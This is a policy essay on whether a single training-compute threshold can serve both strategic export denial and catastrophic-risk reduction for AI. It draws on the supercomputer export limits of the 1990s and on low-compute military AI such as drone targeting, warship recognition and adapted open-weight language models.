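# Whether one compute threshold can mark both militarily useful and catastrophically dangerous AI

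## Two reasons to control AI computing power, and what a threshold measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from data, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic done on specialized chips. People in the field call both the chips and the arithmetic "compute". Since 2022, governments have begun to control it. The United States restricts exports of the fastest AI chips to China and other countries, and the European Union places extra duties on companies whose models took more than a fixed amount of compute to train. That fixed amount is a compute threshold, a quantity above which a legal duty, a license requirement or a ban applies.

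Such rules have two purposes. Strategic denial means restricting a rival state's access to technology so that its military and intelligence services gain less from it. Risk reduction means restricting or supervising AI to prevent catastrophic harm, whoever develops or uses it. Officials pursuing either purpose focus on the same chips and large models, so a single threshold for both is appealing. Whether one can work depends on how much the models that matter for strategic denial overlap with those that matter for risk reduction, and on what a count of computing measures.

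### A lead over a rival, or a level of safety

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, made the case for denial in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this a major change of strategy in *The Illusion of Controls* (2023). Within a month of Sullivan's speech, the United States imposed chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that they were meant to hold back China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional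 weapons and surveillance.

A lead is relative, so a government can widen it by slowing its rival or by speeding up its own industry. Sullivan's speech covered both, with $52 billion for American semiconductors alongside the export controls. Denial is meant to benefit the state's own military, and it gives the government no reason to limit what its own developers build, since a limit would shrink the lead. It does restrict what domestic companies can sell abroad. An American chipmaker, for example, needs a license to ship certain chips to China.

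How large a lead to seek is a political choice, and it changes over time. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China with case-by-case review. Ten months later, BIS tightened another control with a rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centers abroad. In announcing that rule, BIS (2026) also professed a commitment to the worldwide adoption of American technology. Kolja Brockmann, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts protecting a state's own AI industry as a separate motive, alongside military advantage and security risk. This motive usually weighs against broad denial, because companies lose a sale whenever a license is refused.

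Risk reduction has a different measure of success. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal for four governing institutions, describes the goal as a stable state in which governments know of every frontier training run and have grounds to think it safe. "Frontier" models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. No country has to be ahead of another to reach this goal. If two rival countries each train a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, the danger roughly doubles, regardless of which country did so first.

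Risk reduction therefore gives a government strong reason to restrict domestic developers, over whom it has the most power. The same reasoning applies to its armed forces. A model that could escape its operators' control, or that a thief could copy, is still dangerous when a defense ministry funds it. The ministry may answer that it has its own safety procedures, which could be true. It may also answer that limits on its models would let a rival take the lead, but that is the argument for denial, and it applies only if the government is pursuing both denial and risk reduction.

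Controlling access to chips can serve both aims. The same 2025 proposal suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on joining a regime of frontier regulation. A rival state could then get the chips by supervising its own laboratories. Under the policy of denial Sullivan described, China would not get them even if it supervised its laboratories well, because a safe model can still be used to plan a military campaign.

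### Training compute: counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point). It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week.

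For language models there is a simple estimate that needs no knowledge of the chips. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

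C = 6 x parameters x training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives

C = 6 x (70 x 10^9) x (15 x 10^12) = 6.3 x 10^24 FLOP.

This falls somewhat short of the European Union's line of 10^25 and is about a sixteenth of 10^26, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the active part.)

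The estimate covers the main training run, known as pre-training. Developers then refine the model with further training, called fine-tuning, and lawmakers have to decide whether to count it. The EU's AI Act includes it. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because in 2024 it usually took around 1 percent as much computing as pre-training. They concede that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The total excludes inference, which is the computing a model uses when it runs, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold rules, found none that attaches a duty to it.

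### TPP: rating a chip

Export officials license hardware, often before anyone knows what it will train. They measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

Take Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the faster version, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. Without it the speed is half as great, as NVIDIA (2024) notes on an earlier datasheet, and TPP uses the lower figure:

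TPP = 989 x 16 = about 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length keeps the result roughly the same across number formats. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and 1,979 x 8 again comes to about 15,800.

For a data center, the regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, add up the TPP of the individual chips. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. Training compute also depends on how long the chips run and how much of their peak speed they reach. At 40 percent of peak speed, a thousand H100s would take about six months to train the 70-billion-parameter model above, and about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cap on aggregate TPP limits how fast a customer can train a model, but a customer who runs the chips long enough can still exceed a threshold set in FLOP. The cap also limits inference, which matters to an army that already has a model and wants to run it at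 scale.

### Why regulators count compute

Developers know the size of a training run in advance because they have to budget for it. A regulator can therefore impose a duty before the model exists, which would be impossible if the duty depended on testing the finished model. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price that they call optimistic. Chips are also convenient for export officials to control because they are physical goods with published specifications.

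The other reason, that compute is a rough guide to risk, is disputed. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler describe these relationships and accept that each is loose, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk," but they defend it as a first filter for further scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise advises against using compute alone, partly because different kinds of model need vastly different amounts of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes creating the power to halt AI development worldwide, relies on compute more heavily, on the ground that tests of dangerous capability cannot find failures that nobody thought to test for. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus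 on AI policy* (2025) surveyed the literature and found no agreement.

There is also a practical weakness, because developers supply the figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical means of checking them.

### A line as a sorting test

A compute threshold, like a medical screening test, can produce two kinds of error: misses, which are models below the line that the rule was meant to catch, and false alarms, which are models above it that the rule didn't need to catch. Which models count as errors depends on the rule's aim, so the same threshold can have different error rates for different aims.

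The twelve models in this table are invented.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Useful to a rival's military? | Could cause a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose A | 3 x 10^26 | yes | yes |
| General-purpose B | 2 x 10^26 | yes | yes |
| General-purpose C | 5 x 10^25 | no | no |
| General-purpose D | 1 x 10^25 | no | no |
| General-purpose E | 3 x 10^24 | no | no |
| General-purpose F | 5 x 10^23 | no | no |
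| Product recommendation | 4 x 10^22 | no | no |
| Music tagging | 3 x 10^22 | no | no |
| Dental X-ray reading | 1 x 10^22 | no | no |
| Vehicle recognition from drones | 8 x 10^21 | yes | no |
| Crop-disease recognition | 5 x 10^21 | no | no |
| Radar-signal sorting | 2 x 10^21 | yes | no |

Among the six general-purpose models, a threshold of 10^26 covers only A and B, with no errors for either aim. One threshold works for these models because military usefulness and catastrophic danger both appear as compute grows, at about the same point.

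Small mismatches between the two aims do little harm. Suppose that model C turned out to be good at sifting intercepted messages but still could not cause a catastrophe. A threshold just below C would then suit denial, but it would produce one false alarm for risk reduction. In general, lowering a threshold to suit one aim adds a false alarm for the other with each newly covered model that is harmless by the other aim's standard.

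When the six specialized models are added, a threshold of 10^26 still sorts every model correctly for risk reduction, but for denial it misses two of the four targets, the drone and radar models. A threshold of 10^21 would catch both, along with every other model in the table. Denial would then have eight false alarms, and risk reduction would go from none to ten with no benefit in return. No threshold sorts every model correctly for denial, because the crop-disease model used an amount of compute between those of the drone and radar models.

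Real models are concentrated at the lower end far more than these are. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time of writing. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found a similar problem with the computing power needed for particular tasks. Ordinary business and academic workloads needed more than the harmful uses of small models that he studied, so a limit low enough to stop the harmful uses would also stop the ordinary work. The usual alternative is an end-use control, a rule triggered by what an item will be used for or who will use it, but someone has to find out what the use is.

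The two aims also differ in how much harm a missed case can do. A policy of denial can still work despite many misses, because a rival that gets some of what it wants, late and at a high price, has still lost ground. For risk reduction, a single miss could lead to catastrophe. This is a reason to set the threshold cautiously low for risk reduction, even where the two aims have the same targets, provided the duty on developers above it is light. Wrongly requiring a developer to file a report is more tolerable than wrongly banning sales.

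The thresholds also diverge over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that held for three years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6.3 x 10^24, the amount calculated earlier for the 70-billion-parameter model. A regulator concerned with that capability would have to lower the threshold, unless experience had shown the capability to be harmless or society had learned to cope with it. For denial, the rival's own industry matters more. Once Chinese factories can supply chips of a given speed in quantity, refusing to sell equivalents does little to preserve the American lead, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

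Four questions show which aim a rule serves, and how well. Where is the threshold, and in what unit is it measured? Does the rule bind foreign buyers, domestic developers, or both? Whom does it exempt, and in particular, does it exempt the state's own military? Which dangerous or militarily useful models does it miss, either because they fall below the threshold or because the threshold was never designed to measure them?

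## The supercomputer export limits of the 1990s

The United States tried to mark militarily useful computers with a single number long before it controlled AI chips. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments, recounts how this happened. Until the mid-1980s, the government restricted sales of nearly all computers to communist countries. That became impractical once manufacturers around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department freed machines such as the IBM PC-XT for export. From then on, officials needed a way to distinguish supercomputers from other computers.

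Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest supercomputers, which they listed by model name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP combines the speed of a computer's processors with the length of the numbers they handle, and partly accounts for how fast data moves inside the machine. It resembles the TPP used in today's chip rules, and both measure theoretical peak performance. A 16-processor Cray C916, among the most powerful computers of 1995, was rated at 21,125 MTOPS, or about 21 billion operations per second. A single H100 chip can perform more than 40,000 times as many operations per second, though on shorter numbers.

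The 1991 limit was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Within two years, makers of desktop workstations found that their products counted as supercomputers. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee asked him to lift the limit because her company was building workstations that exceeded it. The government raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994 and was reviewing it again a year later.

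### How to look for a defensible number

Goodman and colleagues began with three conditions for any limit. Some important military problems had to require fast computers, hostile countries had to be able to work on those problems, and the computers had to be of a kind that governments could control. They left the second condition mostly to the intelligence agencies and quantified the other two.

For controllability, Goodman and colleagues looked for a floor set by the fastest computers that were too common to track. Small, cheap machines are hard to track, especially when dealers sell them by the thousand and owners can upgrade them without the maker's help. In March 1994, for example, a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A customer could buy the small version, which fell below the export limit, and add processors later. Goodman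 and colleagues assumed that a computer model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, once a second-hand market has formed. That assumption put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The researchers then needed to find the minimum computing power for each military application. Defense Department records covered about 700 applications, but mostly listed the computers people were using or hoped to buy. Those records were a poor guide to the minimum, because engineers who get a faster computer usually find a bigger problem for it. So the researchers interviewed engineers and asked for the least powerful machine that would do the job. The answers were partly guesswork, and because the whole study had to be done in about three months, the team could collect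 them for only a small fraction of the applications.

If an important application needed more computing power than the floor, an export limit could still keep it out of a rival's reach. The limit naturally belonged just below the least demanding such application, where it would exempt as many commercial machines as possible without military harm. If every important application needed less than the floor, no limit would be worth having.

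These are some of the figures that Goodman and colleagues collected:

| Application | Computer in use or planned (MTOPS) | Estimated minimum (MTOPS) | Above the 1995 floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 | no |
| Designing a new strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 | no |
| Detecting anti-ship missiles by infrared, aboard ship | about 13,000 | about 7,400 | yes |
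| Modeling sound in shallow water | 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 | yes |
| Weather forecasts at 45 km resolution | 10,625 | about 10,000 | yes |
| Modeling turbulent flow to make submarines quieter | 21,125 | 21,125 | yes |

Nuclear weapons were a traditional reason for the limits, but not a strong one. American scientists designed the first bombs with mechanical calculators, and by 1995 a personal computer was enough for a basic design. More advanced weapons took at least 1,500 MTOPS, which was still below the floor, and they depended more on data from test explosions than on computing power. Codebreaking, the other traditional reason, no longer applied. More than two-thirds of the weapons research and development applications with usable data could run on computers whose export nobody could control.

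The remaining applications above the floor fell into two groups, one starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and the other at about 10,000. Goodman and colleagues concluded that a limit of 7,000 would protect nearly everything that a limit of 4,000 did. A higher limit would no longer protect the shipboard missile defense in the table, radar imaging, or the development of acoustic sensors. Their study, *Building on the Basics*, provided much of the basis for the changes President Clinton announced in October 1995.

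### Two limits for the same computer

The new rules sorted countries into four tiers, an arrangement that the United States briefly revived for AI chips in 2025. Allies faced the fewest restrictions, while the rules all but banned exports to countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. Tier 3, which held sensitive destinations such as Russia and China, had two limits. Civilian buyers there needed a license for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. Military buyers needed one for slower machines too.

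Weather forecasting shows why there was a second limit. Military and civilian forecasters use the same basic techniques, so a computer with a given MTOPS rating can warn farmers of a storm or help an air force choose the day of an attack. With only one limit, officials would have had to block both sales or allow both. Taking the buyer's identity into account let them treat the sales differently, but only if they knew who the buyer was and trusted that the computer would stay with that buyer. Companies that sold through dealers often did not know where their machines ended up.

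The United States already had a stricter version of the same idea for its most powerful exports. It could make a sale conditional on safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded what the computer was doing, and restrictions on who could use it. India's weather bureau received a Cray X-MP on such terms in 1986, and the safeguards kept the country's other scientists away from it, as intended. But Indian institutes, frustrated by the conditions and the price, built their own supercomputers from commercially available processors. The Param 8600 of 1992 had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second, and within a few years customers in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom had installed Param machines.

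### Clusters of ordinary machines

An MTOPS limit applied to one computer at a time. By the mid-1990s, though, anyone could link workstations into a cluster with standard networking equipment and coordinate them with free software from the internet. Each machine might fall far below the limit, and the export rules had no approved method of calculating a CTP for the whole cluster.

How much a cluster could do depended on the task. When computers break a code by trying every key, each can work through its own share alone, so adding computers helps almost without limit. But in weather forecasting, what happens in one part of the map affects the next, so the computers must constantly exchange results. In one test that Goodman and colleagues cite, 16 workstations with a combined rating of about 640 MTOPS ran a weather model at a quarter of the speed of a one-processor Cray rated at 500 MTOPS.

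Clusters were difficult to fit into a policy built on one number. Counting them at their combined rating would have raised the floor so far that hardly any limit made sense, even though many military programs still ran badly on them. Goodman and colleagues left clusters out when they set the floor, but warned that the technology was improving fast. By 1998 the problem was harder to ignore, and the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) listed the ability to solve large problems on networks of smaller systems among the main findings of a follow-up study. Later, the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defined a high-performance computer as either a supercomputer or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers, so the category the government was trying to control included equipment that any office could buy.

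The rating also did not account for how much memory a computer had or whether it could survive the vibration in an aircraft. It left out software too, which could matter more than the hardware. In late 1990 the American military's communications network in the Persian Gulf, which ran mostly on workstations rated at about 21 and 53 MTOPS, could not cope with the demands on it. By the start of the ground war in February 1991 it was working efficiently on the same hardware, and all of the improvement came from better software.

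### Raising the limit, and arguing about it

A fixed limit becomes stricter every year as ordinary computers get faster. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described fixed supercomputer thresholds as obsolete. The government kept raising them. The 1995 reform allowed civilian buyers in Russia and China up to 7,000 MTOPS, about 36 times the 1991 threshold. Goodman and colleagues noticed that officials tended to put off reviews until industry pressure forced one, so they recommended a review at least once a year.

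Congress made the process slower and, in principle, more careful. According to GAO, the defense act for 1998 required the president to justify each new limit for sensitive countries in a report. The report had to cover whether other countries were selling computers with performance between the old limit and the new one, and every militarily significant use a buyer could make of them. Goodman and colleagues had tried to answer similar questions in 1995.

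GAO found in 1998 that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not worked out how particular countries might use these computers for military purposes, or at what level of performance. Other critics said that the 1995 study had too little evidence behind it and that the government had relaxed the limits without knowing what it was giving up. I think the criticism was fair, since Goodman and colleagues had themselves complained of poor data, but better data would not have changed the fact that the computers were already on the market.

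*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), the follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, was more pessimistic than the first. It found that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". There were plenty of military applications, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that would suffer badly without a computer the United States could control. The study's findings became much of the basis for further changes to the limits in 1999. Commerce eventually replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which gives different weights to different types of processor. This addressed part of the complaint that computers with the same rating could differ in capability, but the new measure still didn't indicate what a buyer would do with the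 computer.

### What the limits did achieve

The limits could be justified even if some countries evaded them. Goodman and colleagues argue that a country evading effective controls pays more, waits longer, goes without the manufacturer's support and training, and runs a high risk of getting caught. They report few known cases of hostile countries secretly obtaining and using Western supercomputers during the Cold War.

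Submarine design illustrates how long the delay could be. One American program for simulating how sound travels through a submarine's structure took 10 to 20 hours per run on a Cray C916, and engineers had to run it at least 2,000 times, for a total of two to five years of continuous computing. On a machine at the 1995 floor, with a fifth of the Cray's rating, the same work would take about 11 to 23 years. In practice it would take even longer, because the fastest uncontrolled machines got their ratings by combining many processors, and the program ran poorly on such machines.

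License applications also told officials who wanted a powerful computer and what for, which they might not otherwise have learned. Goodman and colleagues thought a limit close to the floor, at 4,200 to 5,000 MTOPS, could be useful mainly for prompting closer investigation of individual sales.

Both benefits shrink as the floor rises, and neither extends to applications that were below it from the start. Goodman and colleagues wrote that the government "should not delude itself" that export controls were holding other countries back in those applications.

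### How far the precedent applies to AI

The 1990s experience applies most directly to limits on chips. A limit set in total processing performance (TPP) also doesn't account for what the buyer will do, and it goes out of date for the same reasons. The lesson about clustering applies less directly. Developers routinely train large AI models on thousands of linked chips, so a rule that assessed each machine alone would be inadequate from the start. A limit on aggregate TPP solves this problem in principle, but officials still have to find out where the chips are.

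In the 1990s, the danger of an application had little to do with how much computing it needed. Designing a crude nuclear weapon took less computing than producing a detailed weather forecast, so no MTOPS limit could have separated catastrophic uses from harmless ones, however often the government revised it. If compute is even a rough guide to the risk of general-purpose AI models, a training-compute threshold has a safety justification that the supercomputer limits lacked.

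The supercomputer limits addressed the risk of catastrophe only from abroad. One of their stated purposes was to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, but they applied only to exports. They did not limit the power of the computers that American companies and laboratories could use at home, and the American nuclear weapons program ran its simulations on some of the most powerful machines in existence. The 1990s therefore offer evidence about whether a performance limit can slow a rival, but almost none about whether a government would accept such a limit on itself.

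## Military AI built with modest computing power

Goodman and colleagues asked how little computing power each military job needs when they studied supercomputers, and the same question matters for AI. If armies can get most of what they want from models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at that level does little for strategic denial, even if it suits risk reduction. The war in Ukraine provides some of the best evidence on this, because both sides use AI in combat and investigators can take captured drones apart.

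### Target recognition on a drone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot who steers by live video. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred meters, where jammers protect the most valuable targets. AI helps by taking over the final approach. Once the pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and flips a switch, software on the drone tracks the vehicle and steers toward it, even if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers about this technology for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

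The onboard computer can be very cheap. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a module with a camera and a small circuit board for about $50 to $100. Bondar's interviewees said that automated navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Those figures come from soldiers and from companies with a commercial interest, and highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without help. The Ukrainian military started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

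Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so they can run the models on cheap chips and retrain them quickly when Russian forces change their camouflage. Small models aren't always less accurate. The defense ministry's Avengers team, which builds software to analyze drone footage, found that several small models, each for a particular type of footage, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model.

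Gupta and Reddie (2026) estimate in *The LLM Mirage* that the Ukrainian models have millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models (LLMs). They also estimate that the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer used on some drones, is about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. The H200 performs arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, which has a TPP of 15,800, so this estimate implies a TPP of about 1,100 for the Jetson.

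Ukraine's Zvook listening stations cost around $500 each and identify drones and cruise missiles by their engine noise. When a new type of drone appears, the developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to train the software on it. The supply of recordings limits them, so faster chips would not help.

Russia may have gone further toward autonomy. Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the Russian V2U attack drone is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer capable of recognizing targets, but none of the communication equipment an operator would need to control the drones. The computer was a Chinese minicomputer with a Jetson Orin processor, according to Ukrainian intelligence findings reported by DroneXL (2025).

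Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and TechRadar cautioned that no other source had confirmed Ukraine's classification of the V2U as an AI-enabled weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande later in 2026, is not quite consistent either. It describes the V2U as fully autonomous but also states that nobody has fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish.

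Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells Jetson Orin modules to students, developers and startups, that the modules are not available in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor found violating export controls. American components still reach Russia. In data Bondar examined on 705 AI-related components from Russian drones, US companies accounted for 57 percent of the processors.

Russia has far less capacity to train large models. Its national AI strategy aims to increase domestic computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The starting figure equals the peak speed of about 74 H100s if it refers to 16-bit numbers, or about a thousand if it refers to the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing. Either way, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken years. Russia evidently did not need to be able to train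 a frontier model to make progress with drones.

### Recognizing parts of a warship

Recognizing the radar on a particular class of warship is more specialized than recognizing a truck, but it doesn't necessarily take more computing. In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a dataset of Chinese origin on a public website for sharing training data. It contained 608 photographs and satellite images, mostly of American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. It was called *Zhousidun*, or "Zeus's Shield," after the Chinese name for the ships' Aegis combat system.

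Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, used 557 of the images to train YOLOv8-large, a freely available image-recognition model, and kept the other 51 for testing. The formula for language models does not work here, because an image model uses each parameter many times per picture. Instead, one can take the operations needed to process a picture, multiply by three to include the cost of adjusting the parameters, and then multiply by the number of pictures and the number of passes through them. YOLOv8-large needs about 165 billion operations per picture, and Gupta and colleagues made 200 passes:

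C = 3 x (165 x 10^9) x 557 x 200 = about 5.5 x 10^16 FLOP.

An A100 at peak speed would finish the training in about three minutes. Developers often start from a model that has already learned to recognize everyday objects, and counting that model's training could bring the total to around 3 x 10^19 FLOP, less than a three-millionth of 10^26.

On the 51 test images, the model scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. Gupta and colleagues then created a more realistic test using a computer-generated destroyer at sea, viewed as if from a drone or satellite. The score fell to 0.45, and the model found only 26 percent of the components. From a satellite's angle, it found 18 percent. The researchers thought any military was unlikely to field a model this weak, but they expected that adding a small set of real images could make it powerful. Such images are hard to get because few people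 are able to photograph a foreign destroyer by drone.

They also could not tell who had made the dataset. The account name suggested ShanghaiTech University, but its owner could have been an academic, a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress an employer. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie, who both worked on the earlier paper, describe the dataset with much less caution, saying it was created to train a model to target American and allied ships. The experiment is good evidence that such a model needs little computing power, but it does not show that the Chinese navy has one.

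### Chinese military language models

Language models need far more training, but an army can let someone else do most of it. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, including some from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body. They had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, a language model from the American company Meta, to create ChatBIT, an assistant for intelligence work and military questions. Llama is an open-weight model, which means that Meta published its trained parameters and anyone can run or modify it. Meta trained the original 13-billion-parameter version on about a trillion tokens:

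C = 6 x (13 x 10^9) x (1 x 10^12) = 7.8 x 10^22 FLOP.

Meta's original training used less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, and the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT added very little to that. They fine-tuned Meta's model on about 100,000 military dialogues. If each dialogue had 500 tokens and they went through the collection once, the fine-tuning took about 4 x 10^18 FLOP, or one part in 20,000 of Meta's training. They reported good results, but according to Reuters they did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether the military had put ChatBIT into service.

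By 2025, Chinese military researchers could use a much stronger domestic model, DeepSeek-V3, which is also open-weight. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. This is roughly 40 times as much as the Llama model but only about a thirtieth of 10^26. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year had mentioned DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had also advertised a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. Bondar lists DeepSeek among the foreign open-weight models that Russian developers adapt for government and military use.

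Research papers and tenders are weaker evidence than a captured drone. They show that someone tried an idea or that a military unit wanted to buy something, but not that soldiers use the product or that it works.

In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts awarded by Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies in 2020. Autonomous vehicles were the largest category. Others included surveillance, maintenance, electronic warfare, simulation and target recognition. Many of these are narrow tasks suited to specialized models. However, the contracts predate ChatGPT and public records leave out secret purchases, so these contracts may understate current demand for large models.

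A follow-up study, *Silicon Twist* (2022), looked for the chips behind such systems in Chinese military purchase records. Nearly all of the 97 AI chips the researchers could identify were American designs. The Chinese military wanted American hardware even though it may not have needed to train frontier models.

### Face recognition

Mass surveillance also relies on comparatively small models. Face-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a few hundred numbers, which are similar for two pictures of the same person. Police can then compare a face from a street camera with those on a watchlist.

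Training the large version of ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition method that academic researchers published in 2019, took about 7 x 10^18 FLOP. This estimate uses the same method as for the warship model, with about 24 billion operations per face and about 92 million training pictures, counting repeats. A newer system could use a thousand times as much computing power and still be some 15,000 times below 10^26 FLOP. As another approach, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI suggests adding face-recognition systems by name to international export-control lists.

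The estimates for the different systems compare as follows:

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone target recognition | no estimate; models have millions of parameters | use in combat |
| Warship-component recognition (Zhousidun) | 5.5 x 10^16, or about 3 x 10^19 with earlier training | public dataset only |
| Face recognition (ArcFace) | about 7 x 10^18 | wide use of similar systems |
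| ChatBIT | about 8 x 10^22 | research paper |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 x 10^24 | military tenders and a manufacturer's claims |

### The LLM Mirage

Gupta and Reddie use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief that AI's risks to national security grow with the computing power used to train frontier language models. They make two objections to the compute thresholds that are based on this belief.

One concern is that compute thresholds provide false reassurance. A rule can look strict while the models an enemy would use fall below its threshold, as the drone models do. Chinese companies have also trained strong general-purpose models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with US export controls.

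Gupta and Reddie also argue that the US government never defined the harm it was trying to prevent, so nobody could say what evidence would justify moving a threshold. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a framework to control the worldwide spread of AI chips and model weights. Within four months, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that these decisions became negotiations over business interests because there was no agreed test of the danger.

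A clear definition might not have changed the outcome, since officials in the 1990s had figures for many military applications and still tended to wait for industry pressure before reviewing the limits. But a definition would have made it easier to see what the government was giving up.

Gupta and Reddie propose a definition of weaponized AI based on intent and capability. A system qualifies if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain a "decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict." It also qualifies if it can immediately do these things, whatever its developer intended, or if it makes them substantially easier. Training compute is not a criterion, so a small targeting model could qualify. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not.

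That last distinction may be hard to maintain. The warship experiment used a general-purpose image model, a few hundred labeled pictures and very little computing. For many civilian image models, the main obstacle to military use may be a lack of suitable pictures, and a regulator could not tell who had them by inspecting the model.

The definition also combines capabilities that governments want to deny their rivals with capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands. It counts as weapons both a model that can design a nerve agent and a model that lets a small army destroy a larger one's tanks, without settling who should have either. Most governments would want to keep the nerve-agent model from everyone. They disagree about who should have the anti-tank model, and Ukraine's allies are glad that Ukraine has one.

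Gupta and Reddie would keep thresholds but use tests of dangerous tasks to set them. Each test would specify the data, the hardware, the operating conditions and a measure of success. A military test might measure how well a system recognizes vehicles when its sensors are failing. A chemical test would require a model to design a new toxic molecule, since answering questions about known ones proves much less.

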